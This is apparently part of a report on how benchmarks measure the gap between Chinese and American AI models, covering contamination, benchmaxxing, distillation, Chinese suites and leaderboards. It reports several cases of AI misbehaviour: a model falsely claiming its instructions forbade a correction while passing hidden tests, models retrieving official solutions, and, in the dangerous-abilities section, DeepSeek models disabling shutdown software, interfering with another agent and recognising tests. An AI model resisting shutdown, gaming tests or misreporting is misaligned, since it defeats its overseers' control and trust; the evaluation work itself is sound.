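*Test of Time* (2025) describes the two ways researchers usually look for contamination. They rewrite a benchmark's questions and see whether the model's score falls, or they compare its scores on questions published before and after its training data ends. Both methods can mislead because the rewritten or newer questions may be harder. Researchers can also keep a test off the internet until the models have taken it. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) did this with questions on company reports, which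 it gave to twenty models.

Qin, Xie, Li and colleagues, some of whom work at GAIR, a research group in Shanghai, published more direct evidence in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026). They studied four Chinese base models, which have finished the first and largest stage of training but have not yet learnt to behave as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark, and let it keep writing after it had answered. A base model will normally go on to invent more questions in the same style, but some of these wrote out the benchmark's next real questions, in order and with the official answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base also reproduced the benchmark's misspelling "examble".

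The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, its options and its reference answer. By that measure, 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, had leaked into the Baidu model, along with 80% of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong:

| Base model | Developer | Reported average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
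|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | Baidu | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | Xiaomi | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | Tencent | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | DeepSeek | 78.0 | 76.5 |

Baidu's model fell from first place to last. The right-hand column underestimates ability, because a model could have solved some leaked questions without having seen them. Each model's true figure lies between the two columns.

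The last row is the most useful for the dispute about V4 Pro. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the smaller model of the same generation, lost only 1.5 points and reproduced none of the questions in GPQA-Main, the larger set from which GPQA-Diamond comes. The method can miss contamination, and it cannot detect any that entered in later training. Still, this result makes copied test questions an unlikely explanation for most of V4 Pro's good public scores. The results also show that "Chinese models" is too broad a category here, since Baidu's result is so different from DeepSeek's.

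Kimi K3.1 Pro raised suspicions about its later training. When Moonshot launched the model in October, it passed even OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). On 3 November, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research reported that in 23% of its attempts at Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks, the model's output included grading rules that appear only in the benchmark's hidden tests. When they edited a task to contradict such a rule, the model still followed the original rule.

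Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment with one attempt per task. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated a hidden rule in 9 of 63 tasks, and the earlier Kimi K3 did so in only one. In one task, on measuring radioactivity in food, K3.1 Pro described a correction as physically justified but left it out on the grounds that its instructions forbade it. The instructions contained no such rule, and the submitted answer passed the hidden test. An automatic judge counted the cases, and a strong model will sometimes guess a sensible rule. But guessing can hardly explain the whole jump from one task to nine, because K3.1 Pro is K3 with more training. These results don't show how many points the model gained.

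### Do American models show the same drop?

Public test scores do show signs of contamination. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of three American models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI had GPT-5 question each model about every task for up to 15 turns, varying its prompts to draw out details it had not supplied. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the official repair or exact wording from the task description. Gemini reproduced one repair, including the line numbers, when given little more than the task's ID.

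OpenAI also examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which an older model had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In many cases, the tests reject correct solutions or check for something the task doesn't mention. A model that failed all of these roughly 82 flawed tasks could score at most about 84%. In CAISI's July tests, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87% and Claude Mythos Preview almost 90%, so both must have passed some of the flawed tasks, either by guessing well or by remembering what the tests required.

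*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) found similar signs in newer models. The researchers removed parts of test questions that a model could not work out from the remaining text, then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to fill them in. All three succeeded substantially more often on established benchmarks than on newly written ones. Scores can also rise without contamination of the training data. Vaughan (2026) describes an audit in which Claude Opus models found the official solutions in a software project's version history, which the testers had left accessible.

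These studies don't show whether Chinese scores are more inflated than American ones, since OpenAI tested no Chinese models and Qin and colleagues tested no American ones. Qin's tests would be hard to repeat on the best American models, whose developers do not release base versions. Chinese labs are easier to catch partly because they are more open, which lets outsiders use methods that would not work on Claude or GPT.

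### Training aimed at the benchmark

Developers can raise a score without using any test questions by training the model on thousands of similar problems or on the exact answer format, or by working out what the grader rewards. People in the field call this "benchmaxxing". A model that has memorised the answers through contamination will do badly even on new questions of the same type. A benchmaxxed model will do well on those but badly when the task changes in a way its training did not cover.

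MaxxBench, by Gavin Lo and Justin Lo, tests whether public scores overstate ability by changing the requirements or the starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks. When Qin and colleagues ran it, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops of 13 to 16 points exceed many of the differences between models in launch announcements, though part of each drop may occur because the altered tasks are harder for all models.

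The same numbers also show real progress. V4 Pro solved 8% of DeepSWE when the benchmark was new. A few months later, the lighter V4.1 Flash solved 62.5% of altered versions of the same tasks. The two results come from different test set-ups, and practice on the original tasks probably helps with altered versions, but familiarity seems unlikely to explain most of the rise from 8%. Scores on new benchmarks rise quickly for American models too. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-Bench Verified, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

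In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) noted a milder way to make a model look better. Moonshot ran all of K3's benchmarks at maximum effort, which typically meant using many more tokens than its American competitors did in similar tests. He concluded that K3's scores modestly overstated its ability compared with other models, but were still high enough to show that K3 was a strong model.

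### A real weakness in long tasks

PortBench may be hard for V4 Pro because its tasks are long, not because they are secret. The model has to rewrite a complete command-line program, which takes many steps, and mistakes accumulate. CTF-Archive-Diamond also has long tasks, but they come from public puzzles, so the large gap there fits this explanation better than it fits contamination. So does AISI's finding that V4 Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5 through a simulated network attack.

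Task length cannot be the full explanation, because V4 Pro was 33 points behind on ARC-AGI-2, which consists of short puzzles. A tester could separate the effects of length and public availability by comparing four kinds of test: short and public, short and hidden, long and public, and long and hidden. CAISI's suite has only one or two tests in three of these groups. Its results suggest that V4 Pro falls behind on long or unfamiliar tasks, the ones its developer had the least chance to prepare it for.

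A weaker first stage of training may be a common cause. Ryan Greenblatt, whom thezvi cites, estimated the quality of Kimi K3's first training stage from how well the model does mathematics without writing out any steps. He placed it about eight months behind the frontier, and thezvi judged the later training to be closer. If they are right, good later training raises scores on familiar kinds of task first, and the weaker first stage shows in the scores on other tasks.

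### Distillation and the accusations

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It does not make a test score false, since a model that learnt to program from Claude's answers can still program. But a distilled model may be stronger in areas where its developer could collect good answers than in others. Distillation also matters for forecasts, because developers that rely on it would progress more slowly if the leading developers managed to cut off access to their models.

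The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* uses this idea to explain K3's results in July 2026. K3 did very well on general benchmarks but averaged 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models. It never gained full control of the target program in 41 tasks, while the American models did so in 20. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a developer collecting Claude's answers would get few examples of this skill. The explanation is plausible, but the same scores would result if Moonshot had spent less effort on hacking. It doesn't explain the PortBench results, since no filter blocks requests for Claude to translate a program.

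American accusations of distillation grew more specific over 2026. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had complained of it by April, when the White House accused Chinese groups of "industrial-scale" campaigns the day before DeepSeek released V4. Michael Horowitz, in the Council on Foreign Relations assessment, attributed more than 24,000 fake accounts and 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, but Anthropic had given these figures as the total for three labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

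In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Researchers quickly objected that there was no evidence (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). In September, a US government advisory named DeepSeek and Moonshot (Deccan Chronicle 2026, *China Says US Accusations of AI Theft Are 'Groundless'*). At the end of that month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

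Most of the public replies came from the Chinese government. In July it insisted that the country's AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Days later it accused American companies of training on Chinese models' outputs (Deccan Chronicle, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, 2026). In September, the commerce ministry called the American advisory groundless and defended distillation as a common and neutral technique that US companies also use (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

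DeepSeek's researchers told the referees of their paper on the earlier model R1, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learnt by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that its base model had trained on web pages, which contain text written by other AI systems. Mowshowitz thought distillation from Claude was clearly part of the explanation for Kimi K3, but nowhere near all of it. Measuring that part would require the American companies' account records and the Chinese labs' training data, which outsiders cannot inspect.

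## What do Chinese-language test suites add?

Test suites run by Chinese universities, companies and state institutes help fill two gaps in the reports from CAISI and AISI. Among Chinese models, CAISI and AISI have concentrated on those with open weights, so their reports contain almost nothing about ByteDance's Doubao. They also test mostly in English, so their reports don't show whether a Chinese model that trails its American competitors in repairing software knows more than they do about Chinese law.

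### C-Eval and CMMLU

The first widely used Chinese suites resembled school exams. *C-EVAL* (Huang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) has 13,948 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects, at four levels from middle school to professional exams. At its release, only GPT-4 answered more than 60% of the questions correctly on average.

A second suite, *CMMLU* (2023), has 11,528 questions on 67 topics. Some of the answers, such as those about driving rules, are correct only in China. Most models of the time scored below 60%, the pass mark in Chinese exams. Chinese law was especially difficult. *Measuring Massive Multitask Chinese Understanding* (Zeng, April 2023) describes a smaller test in which the best model got only 24% of the legal questions right.

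Models soon scored highly on these exams. The top score on the *C-Eval* page of LLM Reference, a tracking site, is 92.8%, which DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero, an experimental model from January 2025. C-Eval's team had kept the answers private, so developers had to upload their models' answers for marking. In July 2025 the team closed the leaderboard and published the test set, according to a notice on C-Eval's *Leaderboard* page. A high C-Eval score is now weak evidence of a model's ability, because most good models get one and any developer can train on the answers.

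### SuperCLUE

Chinese technology media regularly report the rankings of SuperCLUE, which the CLUE benchmarking team and Westlake University introduced in 2023. Xu, Li and colleagues thought multiple-choice questions were a limited guide to which models users prefer, so in *SuperCLUE* (2023) they added open-ended questions, which GPT-4 marked, and users' votes between pairs of answers.

The current version is quite different. In July 2026, programming as an agent made up 25% of the total score, mathematics 18%, planning 9%, and science, following precise instructions and avoiding invented facts 16% each. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max came first with 71.48 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3 second with 70.68, according to 快科技's *中文大模型谁最强？* (2026). ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.1-pro came third with 65.95 and had the best science score. All 12 models were Chinese, so this edition cannot measure the gap with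 American models.

SuperCLUE's scores also cannot track progress from one edition to the next. In November, Qwen4-Max scored 61.61, Kimi K3.1 Pro 61.46 and Tencent's Hy4 61.01, and SuperCLUE counted them as tied because they were less than a point apart (快科技's *千问、腾讯混元与Kimi并列第一，中文大模型最新榜单公布* (2026)). Qwen4-Max was 18.39 points ahead of its predecessor, the September version of Qwen3.8-Max, which puts that model at about 43. In July, Qwen3.8-Max had scored 71. The test must have become harder, since the model is unlikely to have become that much worse. The November test also had a new part on very long texts.

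The November programming test also appears to have been very small. Qwen4-Max and Hy4 both scored 57.69%, 15.38 points more than their predecessors, and the older Qwen model ran out of time on 69.23% of tasks. These percentages would all fit a set of 26 tasks (15, 4 and 18 out of 26). If programming still made up a quarter of the total, one task would change a model's total score by about one point, which is the full margin within which models count as tied.

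Even so, SuperCLUE is useful for judging closed Chinese models, because it tests them alongside models that foreign evaluators have also tested. Doubao was about five points behind Kimi K3 in July, so it was probably somewhat weaker than K3 on this mix of tasks. In November, Qwen4-Max tied with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI has compared with Claude Mythos 5 in hacking. But the two aren't equal at every skill, since Alibaba's own Terminal-Bench chart had put K3.1 almost 19 points ahead.

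SuperCLUE has sometimes included American models. In its March 2026 ranking of 22 models, the best Chinese model, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, scored 71.53 points, 0.95 behind GPT-5.4 in third place. These figures come from a repost, 天天值得买's *2026国产AI多极引领，海外仅剩三短板* (2026), and deserve less weight than a report from the testers. They make the gap look much smaller than CAISI did a month later, when it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. But the two tested different Chinese models, and nobody has converted SuperCLUE's points into months.

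### State-backed and investor-run suites

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, runs OpenCompass, which combines public rankings with a free toolkit for developers to test their own models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which the city government supports, runs a similar platform called FlagEval. Both institutes also build AI models, so they are not entirely neutral.

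The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, runs a test suite called Fangsheng and certifies companies' AI products against standards it helps to write. A CAICT certificate is useful to a company selling to Chinese public bodies, but much less useful to an outsider who wants to compare that company's model with Claude or GPT.

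The investment firm HongShan, formerly the Chinese arm of Sequoia Capital, launched xbench in 2025 to test models on professional work such as recruitment and marketing. *xbench* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) lists contributors from 18 universities, including Tsinghua, Stanford and Oxford. The xbench search test has 100 questions on subjects such as Chinese stock exchanges and the founders of Alibaba, and *ReThinker* (2026) reports that experts keep refreshing them. That makes contamination less likely, but it also makes scores hard to compare from year to year. HongShan was an early investor in Moonshot, so it has a financial interest in one of the developers that xbench can rank.

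### How local knowledge changes a ranking

*Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024), a test built by researchers at Alibaba's shopping division, shows how much an average can hide. It has 3,000 short factual questions, each with a single answer that does not change over time. The researchers would reject a question about the year the Ming emperor Zhu Qizhen took the throne, because he did so twice, in 1435 and 1457. They also discarded any question that four strong models all answered correctly.

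Their main measure, the F-score, combines the share of all questions a model answers correctly with its accuracy on the questions it attempts. OpenAI's o1-preview came first overall and Doubao second:

| Topic | Questions | o1-preview | Doubao-pro-32k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese culture | 323 | 45.7 | 61.8 |
| Humanities | 623 | 69.8 | 69.3 |
| Engineering and applied science | 473 | 72.4 | 69.0 |
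| Life, art and culture | 602 | 65.0 | 56.1 |
| Society | 450 | 73.5 | 64.2 |
| Natural science | 529 | 72.3 | 70.4 |
| All questions | 3,000 | 67.9 | 65.3 |

Doubao leads by 16.1 points on Chinese culture. On the other five topics together, weighted by their number of questions, o1-preview leads by about 4.7. If *c* is the share of questions about Chinese culture, then roughly:

o1-preview's overall lead = 4.7 × (1 − *c*) − 16.1 × *c*

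Chinese culture makes up 10.8% of the questions, which gives the other model a lead of about 2.5 points, close to the published 2.6. The lead disappears when the share reaches just over 22%. A test-writer could therefore have put the Chinese model first by including two and a half times as many questions on Chinese culture, with no change to either model.

The right share depends on what the reader wants to know. A Chinese publisher of history textbooks should care most about the first row. Someone comparing the two countries' ability to build AI should give that row little weight, because it mostly reflects how much Chinese text each developer trained on. The scores don't seem to favour Alibaba, which wrote the test, since its Qwen-Max came fifth.

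This advantage in memorised knowledge also shrinks when models can look things up. GPT-4o's lead over a very small Qwen model fell from 42.4 points without a search tool to 9.3 points with one.

The questions in this example all test recall, not reasoning. The best evidence on reasoning comes from a laboratory at the University of Hong Kong's business school, which tested Chinese and American models in Chinese during 2025. In its first ranking, Doubao 1.5 Pro came first overall and GPT-5 second, as 蒋, 鲁 and colleagues (2025) reported in *大语言模型推理能力榜*. But other models led each half of the test, with OpenAI's o3 scoring best in basic logic and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in reasoning about everyday situations.

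That ranking also used GPT-5 in "auto" mode, in which the system decides how long to think. The laboratory's *Evaluation of Olympiad Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts* reports that GPT-5 scored 48 on olympiad problems in Chinese in thinking mode, but only 22 in auto mode. The best Chinese models scored 28, so testing GPT-5 only in auto mode would have made the strongest model in the test appear weaker than several Chinese ones. The laboratory's full report, *中文语境下高阶人工智能模型推理能力评测报告* (2025), concluded that American models led overall in advanced reasoning, even though the tests were in Chinese.

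The language of a question can affect a model's score. *CS-Bench* (2024) contains the same computer science test in Chinese and English, which separates skill in the subject from skill in the language. Meta's smaller Llama 3 model scored 7.7 points lower in Chinese than in English. Several American models lost points because of the language, though GPT-4o still got the best Chinese score. These models are now old, and the penalty may well be smaller for current ones.

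Some Chinese-language suites test skills that have no English equivalent. *AncientBench* (2025), developed in consultation with archaeologists, tests whether models can read excavated Chinese documents. Its ten tasks include recognising the parts of a character, working out its pronunciation and translating a text. A high score would matter to a museum, but it would be very weak evidence about frontier capabilities.

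### Searching the Chinese web

Chinese models did not do best at finding information on Chinese websites in a 2025 test. *BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 systems on 289 questions written in Chinese. OpenAI's Deep Research answered 42.9% correctly, compared with 26.0% for Doubao's search mode.

The researchers, from Peking University, Alibaba and elsewhere, started each question from a known fact and worked backwards. One question requires naming a television drama from three clues: the year the second female lead entered show business, the home town of the leading actress's husband, and the leading actor's later appearance on the Spring Festival gala. The answer is easy to check, but a single search will not find it. Annotators tried each question on Baidu, Bing and Google, and revised it if the answer appeared on the first page of results. They later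 removed 76 questions that a colleague could solve within ten minutes and 115 that had more than one possible answer.

Translating an English search test would not have worked as well, because Chinese information is spread over different sites, often under inconsistent names, and search engines index some of it badly. The results suggest that planning a long search mattered more than familiarity with the Chinese web. A search tool could even lower a model's score. DeepSeek's R1 answered 23.2% of the questions correctly from memory, but only 7.6% with web search on.

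These results are from April 2025, and the models have changed completely since. The questions are also public, so a newer model could score high partly because it was trained on them.

### Who writes the tests, and what they leave out

Commercial ties are common among evaluators in both China and the United States. In *“跑高分”不等于“能交付”*, published on 钛媒体 in October, the commentator Alter (2026) concluded that no truly disinterested third party exists in model testing. Alter's main example was Surge AI, an American company that ranks models and also sells training data to the laboratories that make them. In *大模型榜单，能不能信？*, published in June, 雷 (2026) judged SuperCLUE relatively neutral because an independent organisation runs it, but noted that it chooses its own weights and marking rules and discloses only some of them.

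Developers use the rankings in their marketing, which gives them a reason to prepare for the tests. In spring 2024 the Chinese company SenseTime advertised that it had overtaken OpenAI, citing SuperCLUE scores of 80.03 for its new model and 79.13 for GPT-4 Turbo. Under the rule SuperCLUE used in November 2026, the two models would have tied. SenseTime's model was also clearly behind GPT-4 Turbo in programming.

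Politics also affects the suites. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so developers train their models to avoid subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Evaluators in China have little reason to ask about such subjects, so the suites are a poor test of a model's knowledge of modern Chinese history. Political rules can also raise Chinese models' scores. In its 2026 test of 28 models that interpret images, the Hong Kong laboratory found that foreign models were stronger at logical reasoning, while Chinese models did very well on safety and compliance in Chinese settings (蒋, 鲁 and colleagues (2026), in *多模态大模型图像理解能力年度报告*). If a ranking combines safety and compliance scores with ability scores, part of a Chinese model's total reflects how well it follows Chinese norms.

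Chinese testers also have trouble reaching American models because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their services in mainland China. Testers there need a partner abroad or a reseller. A reseller may provide an older version or a cheaper setting without saying so, which would make American models look weaker than they are. These access problems may be one reason SuperCLUE's July ranking had no American models.

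American tests have the opposite problem. Alter pointed out that on one of Surge's programming benchmarks, Claude, GPT and Gemini ran inside their own developers' scaffolds, while GLM, Kimi and Tencent's model ran inside a third-party one. The best Chinese model, Qwen3.8-Max, solved 20.6% of the tasks, and the best American models solved 41.7%. Qwen ran inside Alibaba's own scaffold, so scaffolds cannot explain the whole difference. Chinese models scored 2% or less on Surge's health-care tasks, but American experts wrote those tasks, and some covered insurance and compliance rules that differ between countries. Alter thought Chinese models were clearly behind on these long tasks, but that only tests built around Chinese business processes could show how much of the gap came from the test conditions.

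### Chinese tests for dangerous abilities

Several Chinese groups now test whether models could help with serious harm or escape human control. A company that wants a high score in programming has reason to want a low score for building weapons, which reassures regulators and the public. If commercial ties distort the results of these tests, they will tend to make the model look less capable.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (November 2026) reported tests of an August version of V4 Pro. DeepSeek commissioned the work from Concordia, a Chinese AI safety organisation. According to Concordia, the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek could not review or veto the findings. The report compared this version with the earlier V4 Pro, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

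Concordia found that V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas it tested: hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. The model could help someone find and exploit a software flaw but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target on its own. In biology, it beat human baselines on some tests. CAISI and AISI also put V4 Pro behind the best models, and agreement from a Chinese tester is useful support, though DeepSeek's incentive to look harmless would also favor this finding.

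Concordia tested through an API, not on the downloaded weights. It checked for contamination, for refusals that might be mistaken for inability, and for signs that the model had detected it was being tested. V4 Pro often did detect this, especially in tests of whether it would resist being shut down. It rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases without added safeguards and in 12% with them.

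The month before, the Beijing group Fangcun AI had published tests of a newer model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017. Fangcun's core members come from Tsinghua University, and the group said DeepSeek had given it no money, free computing or special access. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) called the report an unusual public assessment of a Chinese model by a Chinese group. Fangcun ran 34 evaluations through DeepSeek's public API, mainly to see whether an agent using the model would exceed its instructions, avoid oversight or manipulate people.

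The model did better than earlier V4 versions in several tests, including one on blackmail. When warned of an imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, compared with 2% when it was also explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. In another test, it stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

These results measure the model's behaviour more than its capability. A weaker model might leave the shutdown software alone only because it cannot work out how to disable it. Fangcun also warned that the model often seemed to recognise the tests, so it might behave differently in normal use.

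Other Chinese groups compare models from several countries. Concordia's monitoring platform covers 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Shanghai AI Laboratory has its own programme, and AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)* deals with hacking, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. Because these groups test Chinese and American models side by side, their results can also help to measure the gap between them in the abilities that worry governments most.

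### Russia's MERA

Russia's main equivalent is MERA, which the AI Alliance, an industry association whose members include Sber and Yandex, launched in 2023. Its first version had 21 tasks, including questions from the national school-leaving exam and a popular quiz game. The organisers keep the answers private, and developers upload their models' responses for marking, as they once did with C-Eval. MERA can provide scores for Russian models that Western leaderboards seldom include, and it tests knowledge of Russian language and culture that English suites miss.

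The benchmark's testers have closer ties to model developers than most of the Chinese suites' testers do, because the makers of Russia's two best-known model families belong to the association behind it. Outsiders can at least check the open-weight models' scores by running the tests themselves.

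## How far can leaderboards be trusted to show the gap between countries?

Journalists and officials usually take their figures for the gap between American and Chinese models from three international leaderboards. Arena ranks models by its users' votes. LiveBench averages scores on questions that its team keeps replacing. Artificial Analysis averages nine benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. The results can differ widely. In October 2026, China was about 3% behind on one leaderboard and 12 points behind on another, which uses a scale of 100.

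### Arena and the 2.7% gap

A visitor to Arena types a request and gets two answers from unnamed models. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and only then sees the names. Arena turns the votes into ratings using a formula that chess players will recognise:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

Two models with equal ratings should each win half of their contests. With a 40-point lead, the higher-rated model should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.1)) of them, or about 56%. With a 100-point lead, it should win 64%.

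The 2026 edition of Stanford University's annual AI Index described the gap between the top American and Chinese models as "effectively closed". In March the best American model led by 2.7%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The 2025 edition calculated the gap from Arena ratings. If the 2026 edition did the same, the lead was about 40 points, because the top ratings were around 1,500, and users would have preferred the American model in about 56 of every 100 contests that had a winner.

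Unlike the 56%, the 2.7% has no clear meaning, because Arena's scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would widen it to 8%, but neither would change any predicted vote. Testers do change these scales. Artificial Analysis used to set one of its rating scales so that human experts scored 1,000, and in September 2026 it switched to a scale on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 1,600.

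Votes also reflect only what a visitor can judge in a few minutes. Most people can tell which of two web pages looks better, but few will check a long proof or find a fault in a large program. When both models answer a simple request well, the vote doesn't show which one is better at harder requests. Arena therefore probably makes the gap look smaller than it is on difficult work. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked first on Arena's web-development board, while Artificial Analysis (2026) placed it third overall. On the hacking benchmark ExploitBench, K3 scored less than half as high as the leading American models.

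### Private tests and tuned variants

Developers can also influence their own Arena ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Arena had let a few large companies test many unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta leading up to the release of Llama 4.

This would help even a company whose versions were all identical. If each rating has a random error of about 10 points, the highest-rated of 27 identical versions will score about 20 points too high on average. That is half the 40-point lead one country had over the other in the example above. If the versions differ, the company also learns which style of answer voters like.

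"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper, estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data from Arena's contests, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. In the paper's experiment, training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on questions like those Arena's visitors ask. Most of the companies that benefited were American, so in 2024 and early 2025 this unequal access to data probably made Chinese models look further behind than they were.

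Meta provided the clearest case of a tuned variant. In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had adapted for conversation reached second place on Arena. The version Meta offered for download ranked 32nd once Arena added it.

Arena responded by tightening its rules on what developers may submit. It disputed parts of the paper, arguing that a published model keeps collecting new votes, which gradually reduce the effect of a lucky start. It now marks scores from pre-release testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, and its default ranking corrects for the length and formatting of answers. These changes should reduce the effect of luck, but companies can still use private tests to learn what voters like, and correcting for formatting doesn't fully remove that advantage.

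### LiveBench and the shrinking gap

LiveBench bases its questions on recent material, such as new mathematics competitions and research papers, and a program marks each answer against a known solution. Replacing the questions makes contamination less likely, and automatic marking means that models can't gain points by appealing to human voters. The protection against contamination weakens between updates, because developers have time to train on questions that have become public.

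Bloomberg Intelligence used LiveBench to track the gap between Chinese and US models through 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), it put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October the gap was about 3%, which Bloomberg Intelligence linked to DeepSeek's release of V4.1 Flash in September.

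These figures compare only the best models from each country, so a single release can move them. The June improvement followed the release of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which had reached the top of the agentic coding ranking. CAISI's estimate that the same model was about six months behind doesn't contradict this, since CAISI and the leaderboard used different questions and units.

The results for DeepSeek differ even more. In late October, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave an updated V4.1 Flash 32 points on its new index, compared with 58 for the leading American model. The model thus scored 45% below the leader within weeks of helping to cut Bloomberg Intelligence's gap to 3%. Results can also vary widely between indexes from the same tester. On 26 October, 박 (2026) reported in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* that the same updated model ranked second in the world on Artificial Analysis's separate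 hacking index, solving 57% of tasks.

### How Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth to eleventh

The Intelligence Index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Most of its tasks are in English, and Artificial Analysis reports tests in other languages separately. The company runs the tests itself, which makes the scores more comparable than those in launch announcements. But it revised the index repeatedly in 2026, and the gap moved with the revisions:

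| Date in 2026 | Index version | Top American score | Leading Chinese model, weights open or promised | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | 4.0 | 60 | Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, 54 | 6 |
| 16 June | 4.1 | 60 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax-M3, 44 | 16 |
| 17 July | 4.1 | 60 | Kimi K3, 57 | 3 |
| 26 October | 4.3.2 | 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 55 | 3 |
| 27 October | 5.0 | 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | 12 |
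| 30 November | 5.0.1 | 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, about 47 | 18 |

A writer comparing April with October could report that China had halved the gap, while one comparing July with November could report that the gap had grown sixfold.

On 26 October, 박 reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth in the world, three points behind the leader. Five weeks later, 刘 reported that it ranked eleventh, 18 points behind. Nine of the 15 points by which the gap grew came from a new version of the index. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis switched to version 5 and rescored the models, which widened the gap from three points to 12.

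New American models account for most of the other six points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, scored 65 according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, seven points more than the October leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Kimi gained about a point over the same weeks, perhaps because of rounding or because Artificial Analysis regraded its physics test. The split into nine and six points is approximate, because nobody has published a score for Fable 5.2 on the old version, where its lead might have been different.

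Kimi's fall in rank also had both causes. At least six American models were ahead of it on the first day of version 5, so the revision accounts for at least three of the seven places it lost. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place the next day.

A revision can change which model is ahead. On the old version, Kimi led OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 55 to 53, as 송 (2026) reported on 29 October in *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴*. By then, Astra was already ahead by 57 to 46 on version 5.

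Most of the 12-point gap comes from three tests. Multiplying the difference in scores by each test's weight gives its contribution:

| Test | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks at a command line) | 15% | 59 | 34 | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond (expert knowledge and reasoning) | 10% | 68 | 37 | 3.1 points |
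| CritPt v2, hard questions (research-level physics) | 10% | 61 | 45 | 1.6 points |

Version 5 also raised the weight of private tests and held-out answers from 40% to 60%. But training on public tests doesn't seem to explain Kimi's drop, because the two tests that lowered its score most, Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, are both public. In July, Kimi K3 had also come second only to Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a private test that simulates weeks of office work.

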